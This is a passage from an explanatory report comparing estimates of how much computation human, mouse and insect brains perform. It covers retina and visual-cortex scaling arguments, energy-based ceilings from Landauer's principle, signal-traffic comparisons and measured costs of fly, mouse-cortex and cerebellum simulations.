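| Neurons, with 10⁸ in the retina | 10 instructions per second each | 8 | 700 | 9 × 10⁵ |
| Synapses, with 10⁹ in the retina | 1 instruction per second each | 800 to 7,000 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10⁸ to 10⁹ |
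| Energy use | Brain uses about 4,000 times as much | – | – | 4 × 10⁶ |

The estimates for the human brain differ by a factor of about 1,000, and those for the honeybee brain by nearly 3,000. A 500-MIPS computer falls short of even the low estimate for a bee based on synapse count.

Moravec and Sarpeshkar differ even on the retina's mass, which Sarpeshkar puts at 0.4 grams, 20 times Moravec's estimate. Part of the gap may come from defining the retina differently. Moravec describes a patch of edge- and motion-detecting circuitry a tenth of a millimetre thick and two centimetres wide, while Sarpeshkar used a larger area and a greater thickness.

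Anders Sandberg, commenting on Moravec's paper, preferred to scale by neuron count because tissue structure differs between the retina and the brain. He estimated that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's 10⁸ MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But multiplying the 1,000 MIPS for the retina by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 10⁶ to 10⁷ MIPS, so on this basis Moravec's figure is too large.

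Moravec defended scaling by mass and volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should maximise useful computation per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. The retina's neurons are also unusually small and tightly packed, so each is a poor proxy for a large cortical cell with thousands of synapses. This is a reasonable argument against scaling by neuron count, but it doesn't show that a gram of retina and a gram of cortex do the same amount of computation.

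### How much Deep Blue adds

Moravec checked his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the human brain against chess. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov with computing power equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and took this as support for the retina calculation.

The check adds very little, because nobody measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec got 1/30 by dividing the two numbers he wanted to compare. If the human figure were 10⁷ MIPS, the same division would give about 1/3, and if it were 10¹⁰, about 1/3,000. Neither is obviously implausible for a brain that didn't evolve to play chess.

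The match does not rule out human figures below 3 million MIPS, such as the one based on neuron count. Those figures would mean that Kasparov needed more than his whole brain, but only if a brain needs as many operations as Deep Blue to play equally well. Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of positions, and a program that played as well while examining a tenth as many would lower the limit to 300,000 MIPS, even though nobody had learned anything about Kasparov's brain.

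Moravec also checked his estimate using memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have tended to have about one megabyte per MIPS, which again gives 100 million MIPS. But he attributes this ratio to what computer buyers find convenient, and mentions machines with far more or far less memory per MIPS, so there is little reason to expect brains to follow it.

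### Whether the retina is typical

Sandberg also objected that the retina is a highly optimised, fairly uniform flat sheet, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute more. Carlsmith adds that the retina probably changes less with experience and has fewer connections between its cells. Signals also run through it mostly in one direction, with less feedback than in the cortex.

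Not all of these differences imply a higher figure for the brain. Moravec argued that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision matters so much to survival and the retina has to be so thin. If so, his estimate is too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, so evolution may have been freer to find better designs there. Several retina specialists whom Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina, and one, Markus Meister, didn't consider the retina particularly simplistic compared with other circuits. Carlsmith found the retina's limited capacity to learn the most worrying difference.

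### What Moravec's programs left out

The retina does more than detect edges and motion. It adjusts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day, and it suppresses signals during rapid eye movements. When a bar moves steadily across the field of view, the ganglion cells' activity shifts ahead in the direction of motion, which compensates for the processing delay. If one flash is missing from a regular series, some cells respond strongly when it should have come.

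Newer models capture much of this behaviour by learning from recordings. In *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017), McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that neural networks could predict retinal responses well. In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (2023), Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues examined what such a network had learned. They showed salamander retinas 50 minutes of natural images, jittered to mimic small eye movements, and recorded from the ganglion cells. They then trained a three-layer network to predict the responses. On images it hadn't seen, its accuracy came close to the limit set by the cells' variability. The network also anticipated moving bars and responded to missing flashes, although its training had included neither.

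Such a network reproduces more of what the retina does than Moravec's programs, but it takes far more computation. Carlsmith used a 2019 version of the work, which needed about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict a single ganglion cell. The first layer, which processes the image, uses most of that computation and can serve many cells, so predicting 2,500 cells would take only 2.24 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or about 10⁷ per cell. At that rate, a million ganglion cells would take 10¹³ FLOP/s.

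That total depends on how many cells share the first layer. A typical experiment records from 5 to 15 cells. Dividing the computation among 10 cells would give 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell and 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the retina, 200 times the earlier total.

Carlsmith's other example comes from *Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses* (Batty and colleagues, 2017), which models primate cells with a recurrent network, a type that feeds its results from one time-step into the next. The network accounted for about 80 per cent of the explainable variation in the cells' responses. Carlsmith estimates that each 0.83-millisecond step takes about 10⁵ FLOPs. At 1,200 steps per second, that is roughly 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell, or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina if every ganglion cell needs its own network.

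These results are about 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's 10⁹. At his retina mass of 0.02 grams, they imply the following, in FLOP/s:

| Retina model | Retina | Honeybee | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues | 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Batty and colleagues | 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ |

Carlsmith's various ways of scaling give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the human brain, mostly above his mechanistic range. He treats this as only weak evidence for a higher figure, partly because he is very uncertain about what it would take to extend these models to a whole retina. The models' size also reflects their designers' choices, and nobody has shown that the retina's job requires networks that large. Maheswaranathan and colleagues chose eight types of model cell per layer because that was the fewest that gave nearly the best accuracy,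 but this doesn't establish the minimum number of FLOPs needed.

Moravec also considered a different task. He estimated the computation needed to detect edges and motion, while these networks predict when particular cells will spike. Carlsmith found it surprising that the retina's remaining functions would take 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as edge and motion detection, especially as another expert, Barak Pearlmutter, expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate. General image classifiers are another reason for doubt. They take in about 150,000 numbers per image, compared with 2,500 for the salamander model, and can recognise objects ten times a second with about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, half as much as the salamander model uses.

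The models could understate the computation needed. Experimenters have tested them only on a narrow range of small black-and-white images. The models may also have to reproduce correlations between cells as well as individual responses. The salamander network can't reproduce effects that last longer than 400 milliseconds, such as slow adaptation to changing light. Including that adaptation may add little computation, since Meister thought a model with three variables could capture it.

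### The visual cortex and image classifiers

The method can also be applied to the cortex using image classifiers, programs that sort photographs into categories, because some of what they learn resembles what the visual cortex does. Units in their early layers detect edges at particular angles, as do many neurons in V1, the first cortical area to process vision. In a 2019 study by Cadena and colleagues, a model built on a trained classifier explained about half of the explainable variation in the spiking of monkey V1 neurons.

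Carlsmith started with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier designed to use few operations. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the classifier's top five guesses include the correct label 95 per cent of the time, which is roughly human accuracy. It needs about 10⁹ FLOPs per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so matching that rate takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

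Scaling an estimate from the visual cortex to the whole brain requires knowing what share of the brain the visual cortex makes up. Carlsmith put V1 at 0.3 to 3 per cent of the brain's neurons, and the whole visual cortex at 1 to 10 per cent. He then had to guess how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes into recognising images, and how much more computation a classifier would need to match a person fully at that task.

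| Case | Capacity used for recognising images | Share of the whole brain | Extra computation to match people | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of visual cortex | 0.1 to 1% | 10 times | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% of visual cortex | 0.01 to 0.1% | 100 times | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003 to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

In the middle case, the classifier needs 10¹² FLOP/s after the adjustment, and dividing by 0.1 per cent gives 10¹⁵ for the human brain. Scaling that figure by number of neurons would give about 10¹² to 10¹³ FLOP/s for a mouse and 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ for a honeybee. The honeybee figure assumes that a bee neuron does as much computation as a human neuron, even though bees have no cortex.

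Carlsmith acknowledges that the inputs are imprecise. The factor of 10 is roughly the ratio of the optic nerve's million fibres to a classifier's 150,000 input values. The factor of 100 is the extra computation used by a larger classifier that handles unfamiliar photographs better, and he says he made up the last tenfold increase.

The choice of classifier matters just as much. A blog post, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, used CoAtNet-7, which takes 2.6 × 10¹² FLOPs per image, and compared it with the whole of V1:

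(86 billion ÷ 280 million neurons) × 2.6 × 10¹² FLOPs × 10 images per second ≈ 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

Putting EfficientNet-B2 into the same formula gives about 3 × 10¹². The post's result falls within Carlsmith's middle case only because it combines a classifier that needs much more compute with a much larger share of the brain.

### Why matching a benchmark isn't matching the cortex

According to the post itself, the comparison fails because V1 handles far more than still images of 512 by 512 pixels. The eye has about 120 million rods, the cells that detect dim light. The visual system assembles a scene from blurred fragments as the eyes move, and it also follows changes over time. The primate visual cortex passes signals around in loops, whereas many successful classifiers pass them only forwards (Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020).

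Much of the activity in V1 is unrelated to the image. In mice, it also reflects the animal's movements and where the animal judges itself to be in a virtual maze. Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 neurons in monkeys, and the image explained more than 15 per cent of a neuron's variation in only about half of them. In that half, it explained 28 per cent on average. The classifier-based model captured about half of this image-driven variation, so it accounted for roughly 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5, or 7 per cent, of V1's total variation. Carlsmith mentions 7 per cent as a possible guide to how much of V1 a classifier replaces, but explaining a neuron's activity is different from performing its function.

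People and networks with equal scores on ImageNet still differ in ability. The benchmark has 1,000 categories, while people can probably recognise more than 10,000, including particular faces and their own coffee mugs. In 2019, researchers reported that classifiers did 40 to 45 per cent worse on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to remove helpful cues such as familiar backgrounds. But in a 2018 comparison that showed each image for only a fifth of a second, networks beat people by more than 5 percentage points on unaltered images.

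Better benchmarks would fix some of this, but they wouldn't show what share of the cortex a classifier replaces. Carlsmith compares this to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It isn't clear that the question has an answer, though one might say at least a millionth. He therefore treats the visual-cortex results as only weak evidence that his mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s isn't much too low.

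### Hearing, the cerebellum and Drexler's comparison

Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to two other parts of the brain in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The engineer Lloyd Watts had estimated that matching a person's ability to locate sounds takes 10¹¹ calculations per second. Kurzweil estimated that the regions responsible make up about a thousandth of the brain, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. His other example was a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum that took 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10⁴ per neuron. For 100 billion neurons, that comes to 10¹⁵.

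The cerebellar figure is closer to a mechanistic estimate, because the program simulated neurons and used about as much computation for each as an integrate-and-fire model does. Kurzweil still preferred 10¹⁶ for the whole brain. The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, links his higher figure to a belief that engineers will have to copy the brain's circuits at a fairly low level, whereas Moravec expected them to find shortcuts.

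In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler compared several AI tasks with human abilities. For each task, he estimated what fraction of a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s machine would be needed to do it at human speed, and what fraction of the brain does the equivalent work. Suppose a task takes 0.1 per cent of the machine and 1 per cent of the brain. The machine could then do 1,000 such tasks at once and the brain 100, so the machine would have ten times the brain's capacity.

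AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes Drexler's conclusion that machines of this speed exceed the brain's "basic functional capacity". Using several tasks protects his result against one badly chosen comparison, but not against overestimating the share of the brain that every task uses. If the true shares were a tenth of what he assumed, the estimate of the brain's computing power would be ten times as high. His result is also not independent of Carlsmith's visual-cortex figures, because Drexler's work inspired some of the arguments behind them.

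## Limits from the brain's energy use and internal communication

Another method divides the brain's power supply by the least energy that a step of computation can use. A further method compares how fast the brain and computers move signals around internally. Neither requires knowing how much computation each spike represents or guessing what share of the brain a program replaces.

### The least energy needed to erase a bit

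Erasing a bit means setting it to a known value, such as 0, whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, which lowers the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of the machine. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the machine has to release heat into its surroundings. Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, gives the minimum:

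energy per bit erased = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvins, so each erased bit costs at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Most estimates of the brain's power use are between 10 and 20 watts, and a watt is a joule per second. At 20 watts, the brain can erase at most:

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

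Sandberg's *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016) starts from the same 20 watts but gets 1.6 × 10²², because he uses only 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. He states the same formula, but 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ comes from using the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm (0.693). This is probably a slip, and it makes his limit 2.3 times too high.

### From erased bits to FLOP/s

An ordinary FLOP erases bits. If a computer adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the answer, 81, it can't recover the original two numbers. With 8-bit numbers, each such operation erases at least 8 bits, so a computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's ceiling of 10²¹ FLOP/s comes from this calculation. The most efficient multiplier design he cites also erases 512 bits at intermediate steps of an 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the limit to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

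These limits apply to a computer that does ordinary FLOPs, and the brain may work differently. To make them limits on the FLOP/s needed to match a brain, one has to add two assumptions:

- the smallest useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, on average;
- one FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about that step.

The first assumption could fail because computing can be reversible. If the computer keeps the 58 alongside the 81, it can recover the 23 by subtraction, so it has erased nothing. In theory, any computation can be rebuilt from steps like this, with modestly more time and memory. Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for such steps, so a brain that used them could do far more than 7 × 10²¹ useful steps per second on 20 watts. Carlsmith's example is finding the two prime factors of a large number, which takes many FLOPs but doesn't require erasing any bits, because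 each such number has only one pair of prime factors.

Christiano doesn't think irreversible steps are the natural default either. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, he imagines proteins that directly perform large matrix multiplications, the main operation in artificial neural networks. Landauer's principle would require those multiplications to be reversible, but reversible ones are just as useful for such networks. If such proteins had evolved, brains might have relied on them from the start.

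### Why 10²¹ is still a plausible ceiling

The best reason to doubt that the brain computes reversibly is how much energy its known parts use. At Lennie's 2.4 × 10⁹ molecules of ATP per spike, and about 25 kT per molecule, a cortical spike uses 6 × 10¹⁰ kT, whereas erasing a bit requires 0.69 kT. The physicist David Wolpert told Carlsmith that all the machinery involved serves to pass along a single bit. Brains are also warm and noisy, and they rely on chemicals diffusing across the gaps between neurons, which always increases entropy. Reversible hardware would have to avoid nearly all such losses, and engineers are still far from building it at a useful scale.

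Christiano was willing to bet that the brain needs at least 10 ATP molecules to do work equivalent to one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ of these molecules per second, so on his view 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would be enough to match it. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, was less confident and thought some nearly reversible processes might play a part in the brain's computation.

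Carlsmith judges that there is less than a 10 per cent chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He bases this on these arguments about the brain's hardware, the confidence of several experts, and the lower figures that most other methods give, so it isn't a deduction from physics. He points out that the hardware arguments hardly use Landauer's principle, since they compare FLOPs directly with the energy the brain uses.

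The ceiling is also too high to settle most disputes. It is 10,000 times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, so it is mainly relevant to extreme estimates, such as the 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s needed to simulate every neuron with the large network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained. Sandberg considers another extreme case, a Hodgkin–Huxley model for each of about 8 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which would take 10²¹ FLOP/s. With the corrected energy per bit, a 20-watt computer running at that rate could erase only seven bits per FLOP.

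Dividing the brain's power by the energy its parts actually use gives much lower figures. In 1989, Ralph Merkle assumed 10 watts of usable power and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules for a spike to jump from one gap in an axon's insulation to the next. This allows 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second, from which he estimated 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. Sandberg cites a study of simple model neurons, which found that a network loses about one bit per spike. At 10¹¹ spikes per second, a brain that behaved the same way would need to erase only 10¹¹ bits per second, far below the 7 × 10²¹ its energy supply allows.

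### The ceiling for a mouse and a honeybee

Carlsmith cites a power use of 11.2 watts per kilogram for the human brain. The mouse and honeybee power figures in the table are this rate multiplied by brain masses of 0.4 grams and 1 milligram, so they are scaled from humans and not measured.

| Brain | Power | Most bits erased per second | Most 8-bit FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 11 microwatts | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
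| Mouse | 4.5 milliwatts | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Human | 20 watts | 7 × 10²¹ | 9 × 10²⁰ |

The mouse's true ceiling is probably higher, because rodent cortex uses about three times as much glucose per gram as human cortex. Even the uncorrected ceiling is 100 times the highest mechanistic estimate for a mouse, which is 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Estimates for the honeybee come much closer to its ceiling. With the high synapse count, 100 updates per second, and Carlsmith's high estimates of the computation needed for transmission and learning, a bee would need 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, more than a quarter of its ceiling. Collins's higher figure for the bee, 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, came from a faulty multiplication and is above the ceiling even if each FLOP erases only one bit.

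Energy may also rule out the high case for the bee's synapses. Sandberg reports an estimate by the physicist Karlheinz Meier of 10⁻¹⁴ joules per synaptic transmission. At that rate, 11 microwatts would power about 10⁹ transmissions per second, close to the bee's low case of 8 × 10⁸ and far below the high case of 7 × 10¹¹. Meier's figure is for human brains, though, and insect synapses may use less energy, particularly those that signal without spikes.

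### Whether brains or chips do more per joule

Sandberg points out that anyone comparing the energy efficiency of brains and computers can get whatever answer they want by assuming a number of operations and then working out the energy. People often say that brains are far more efficient. In 2015, for example, the physicist Lawrence Krauss claimed that a computer with the human mind's storage and processing ability would need more than 10 terawatts, a trillion times the brain's 10 watts. Computers then used about 25 billionths of a joule per operation on average, so Sandberg calculated that 10 terawatts would imply 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than most estimates for the brain.

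The same is true of newer comparisons. Sharma estimates that current AI hardware achieves 10¹² to 10¹³ FLOPs per joule after memory and other overheads, and that the brain achieves 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, while *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) assumes 10¹⁸ operations per second on 25 watts. The table compares these and other brain estimates with Sharma's range for chips, assuming the brain uses 20 watts in every row but the last.

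| Assumed FLOP/s for the brain | FLOPs per joule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Carlsmith, low) | 5 × 10¹¹ | Chip 2 to 20 times as efficient |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec, if an instruction is one FLOP) | 5 × 10¹² | About equal |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith, middle) | 5 × 10¹³ | Brain 5 to 50 times as efficient |
| 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith, high) | 5 × 10¹⁵ | Brain 500 to 5,000 times as efficient |
| 10¹⁸ (*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*) | 4 × 10¹⁶ | Brain 4,000 to 40,000 times as efficient |

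The comparison also depends on the choice of machine and number format. LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer at the top of the June 2026 ranking, does about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per joule, according to *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). The ranking is based on 64-bit arithmetic, which takes more energy than the short formats common in AI. Even on Carlsmith's low estimate, the brain is ten times as efficient as LineShine.

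Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, compares the brain with AI chips in two ways and gets opposite results. He first counts each spike through a synapse as one operation, and estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in the survey he uses perform fewer than 3.5 trillion, though some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach that figure.

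He also compares the energy used per word. People speak about 200 words per minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. The 12 language models he examined, running on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, used less. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, but it attributes all of the brain's energy use to speech, although the brain is also seeing, hearing and running the body. Olin-Ammentorp replies that a brain can't switch these functions off. The models' figures are also low because they answer many requests at once, which spreads the energy used to fetch their weights from memory across those requests, whereas a brain is efficient without doing this.

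The comparison favours the brain when it includes the energy used for learning. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a language model with 10 billion weights takes about as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years.

The claim that brains are more efficient than chips is therefore justified only if one already accepts a brain estimate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or more. The brain's efficiency can't be used as evidence for such an estimate, because it is calculated from the estimate.

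### Counting signals instead of operations

Supercomputer builders use traversed edges per second (TEPS) to measure how fast a machine moves data between its parts. The test uses a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). The computer builds a huge random graph, picks a starting node, and follows edges outwards until it has reached every node it can. It runs this search from 64 starting nodes. A machine that follows a billion edges in a tenth of a second scores 10 billion TEPS, or 10 GTEPS.

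Researchers can estimate a brain's traversed edges per second (TEPS) by treating its neurons as nodes, its synapses as edges, and each spike arriving at a synapse as one traversal, although a brain can't run the benchmark itself. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, which gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS for a human brain. It argues that communication is easier to estimate than computation, because spikes carry most long-distance signals and the information in them can be roughly measured.

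AI Impacts (2015) then converts this into FLOP/s. In eight supercomputers, it found an average of 1.7 GTEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If brains have the same ratio, the human brain's figure is:

(0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴) ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

### What is wrong with the conversion

The TEPS figure is just the number of spikes through synapses per second. Converting it at 1.7 GTEPS per trillion FLOP/s works out to about 590 FLOPs for each of these spikes, nearly six times Carlsmith's high figure for transmission. The method therefore does assume a number of FLOPs per synaptic event, but takes it from the design of eight supercomputers rather than from what synapses do.

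The ratio of communication to computation also varies between machines. A Graph500 list, which ranks computers by this test, gives the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku 138,867 GTEPS. Carlsmith puts Fugaku at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so its ratio is only 0.35 GTEPS per trillion FLOP/s. Using that ratio would raise the estimate for the human brain to between 5 × 10¹⁶ and 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Christiano points out that older general-purpose processors did less computation for each unit of communication than today's AI chips, so their ratios would give very low figures for the brain.

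His own comparison, which uses bytes instead of TEPS, gives a much lower result. If a neuron spikes about once per second and the timing matters to the nearest millisecond, each spike can fall in any of 1,000 slots and so conveys about 10 bits. From this and the total length of the brain's wiring, he estimates that the brain moves at most 10¹¹ bytes per second over short distances and 10⁹ over long ones. A V100 moves 10 times the short-distance figure within the chip and 300 times the long-distance figure to other chips. Judging by communication alone, one would guess that the brain's computing power is also no higher than the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

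Two estimates based on communication differ by a factor of at least 100. Carlsmith hadn't checked either in detail and gave them little weight. Both assume that evolution and chip designers divide resources between communication and computation in similar ways, and there is little evidence for that.

### Comparing TEPS directly

TEPS is more useful without the conversion. AI Impacts suggests treating the brain's figure as a minimum for any computer that simulates the brain's connections and spikes. In 2014 the best machine managed 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, near the bottom of the human range. NVIDIA has since reported 4.1 × 10¹⁴ TEPS from a cluster of 8,192 H100 chips, near the top of the range.

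The spike counts for smaller brains can be read as TEPS in the same way, giving 5 × 10⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁰ for a fruit fly and 10¹⁰ to 10¹³ for a mouse. The NVIDIA result works out to 5 × 10¹⁰ TEPS per chip, which is above the top of the fruit fly's range. At that rate, it would take 200 chips to match the top of the mouse's range.

The test graphs differ from brains, however. NVIDIA's graph had 35 trillion edges, while AI Impacts assumes at least 180 trillion synapses for a human brain. Nodes in the test have 32 edges on average, while AI Impacts counts several thousand connections per neuron. But random graphs are probably a hard case, and a brain with many local connections should be easier to traverse. A simulation would also have to update its neurons and synapses as signals arrived, which the test doesn't require.

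## What simulated fly, mouse and human brains have needed

Researchers have run simulations with as many neurons as a fly's brain, a mouse's cortex and a whole human brain. The measured speeds of these runs on known machines can be compared with the estimates made on paper. But each run measures the computing power one model needs, so it is evidence about the brain only to the extent that the model does what the brain does.

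### A fly brain that predicts feeding and grooming

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the female fly connectome into a running model of 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Every neuron follows the same integrate-and-fire rules. The connectome supplies the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, and predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter determine whether its synapses excite or inhibit. The researchers took the other settings from earlier experiments and models, except for how far one synapse shifts the receiving cell's voltage, which they set themselves.

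They first tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. When the model's sugar-sensing neurons spiked 100 times per second, MN9 responded in every run. After they shuffled the synaptic weights at random, MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

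They then switched on 106 types of neuron one at a time in the model, and did the same in living flies using light. The model predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and 10 of those made flies lift the proboscis. So did 4 of the 95 types that the model predicted would not activate MN9. The predictions were therefore 95 per cent correct, but predicting "no" for every type would have been 87 per cent correct. More impressively, the model identified 10 of the 14 types that work.

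The model also identified the known circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae when something touches them. It correctly predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons would strongly activate one cell in this circuit and that another group would not, although both connect to it directly. Of 164 testable predictions, 91 per cent agreed with experiments. Excluding the screen of 106 types, the figure was 84 per cent.

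These results cover two reflexes. The model's neurons are silent until activated, so it does poorly on circuits that depend on constant background inhibition. It also leaves out gap junctions, non-spiking neurons and long-range chemical signals. Usnea, a cell type the model got wrong, seems to signal with neuropeptides.

### The fly model on special chips and in a simulated body

Wang, Theilman and colleagues moved this model onto Intel research chips in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025). Neuromorphic chips like these place small amounts of memory beside many simple processors, which send each other messages when simulated neurons spike. Merging the synapses between each pair of neurons left 15 million connections, which fitted on 12 chips. The chips simulated one second of the sugar test in 0.05 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for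 the original software on a conventional computer.

The sugar test is easy to run because only about 0.3 per cent of the neurons are active. When Wang and colleagues made every neuron spike at a fixed rate, a simulated second took 0.95 seconds at 5 spikes per second and 1.75 seconds at 10. At the higher rate, the 15 million connections carry 1.5 × 10⁸ spikes per second. One addition per spike would use about a millionth of a V100's rated speed, so arithmetic can't explain why 12 chips fell behind real time. Making the time-steps ten times longer removed nine-tenths of the neuron updates but shortened the run by only 19 per cent at this rate, so most of the time went on delivering spikes.

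Memory was the main obstacle to fitting the model on the chips. Some fly neurons have more than 10,000 inputs. The first layout capped the number of inputs and needed 20 chips. The 12-chip layout saved memory by letting inputs with the same weight share one entry, but it sent more messages. Sharing works only because the weights never change, so a simulated fly that learned would need more memory.

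Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a version with a body, which Eon Systems made in March 2026 by connecting an integrate-and-fire model of 139,255 neurons to a simulated fly. The fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae but can't form memories. The article reports 91 per cent "behavior accuracy". Shiu now works at Eon Systems, so this is probably the 91 per cent from the 2024 study. That figure counts correct predictions about neurons and doesn't measure how well a simulated body moves. The female connectome lacks the nerve cord, which controls the legs, so some other program has to turn the brain's output into steps. That makes it hard to tell how much of the walking comes from the simulated brain.

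The fly results fit the low paper estimates. Updating 1.4 × 10⁵ integrate-and-fire cells every 0.1 milliseconds, at 10 FLOPs per update, takes 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor (GPU) can simulate an entire insect-scale nervous system. Nobody knows how much more computing power a simulated fly would need to learn and behave normally.

### A mouse cortex with branching neurons

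The largest detailed mouse simulation, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, covers only the cortex. It has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that each neuron is modeled as a tree of hundreds of interacting compartments, and that one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds to simulate.

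Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, a paper on a later human-scale simulation, give the mouse run's estimated performance as 7.31 petaFLOP/s (7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) on 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine. If the two figures describe the same run, real time would take:

7.31 × 10¹⁵ × 32 ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

That is 2.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for each of the nine million neurons, about 20,000 times the figure for a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley cell. It is close to the 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s needed by the network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one cortical cell. Both figures measure the computation needed to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model, so their agreement doesn't show that a neuron does that much useful work.

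At the same FLOP/s per neuron, simulating a whole mouse brain of 70 million neurons would take 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with simpler model cells, so the choice of cell model changes the estimate by a factor of about 18,000.

Nobody has shown that the simulated mouse cortex can do something a simpler simulation couldn't, so the run doesn't show which cell model is right. The simulated cortex produced resting activity, without learning, neuromodulators or detailed sensory input. Arkhipov presents the run as a test of technical feasibility and says that running such a model doesn't make it "complete or accurate". He also expects that a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku, though fitting a model in memory is easier than running it in real time.

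### Networks of human size

In *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020) simulated a human-scale cerebellum, the part of the brain that holds about 80 per cent of its neurons. Their model had 68 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, and ran on all 82,944 nodes of the K computer, Fugaku's predecessor. Simulating one second of activity took 578 seconds.

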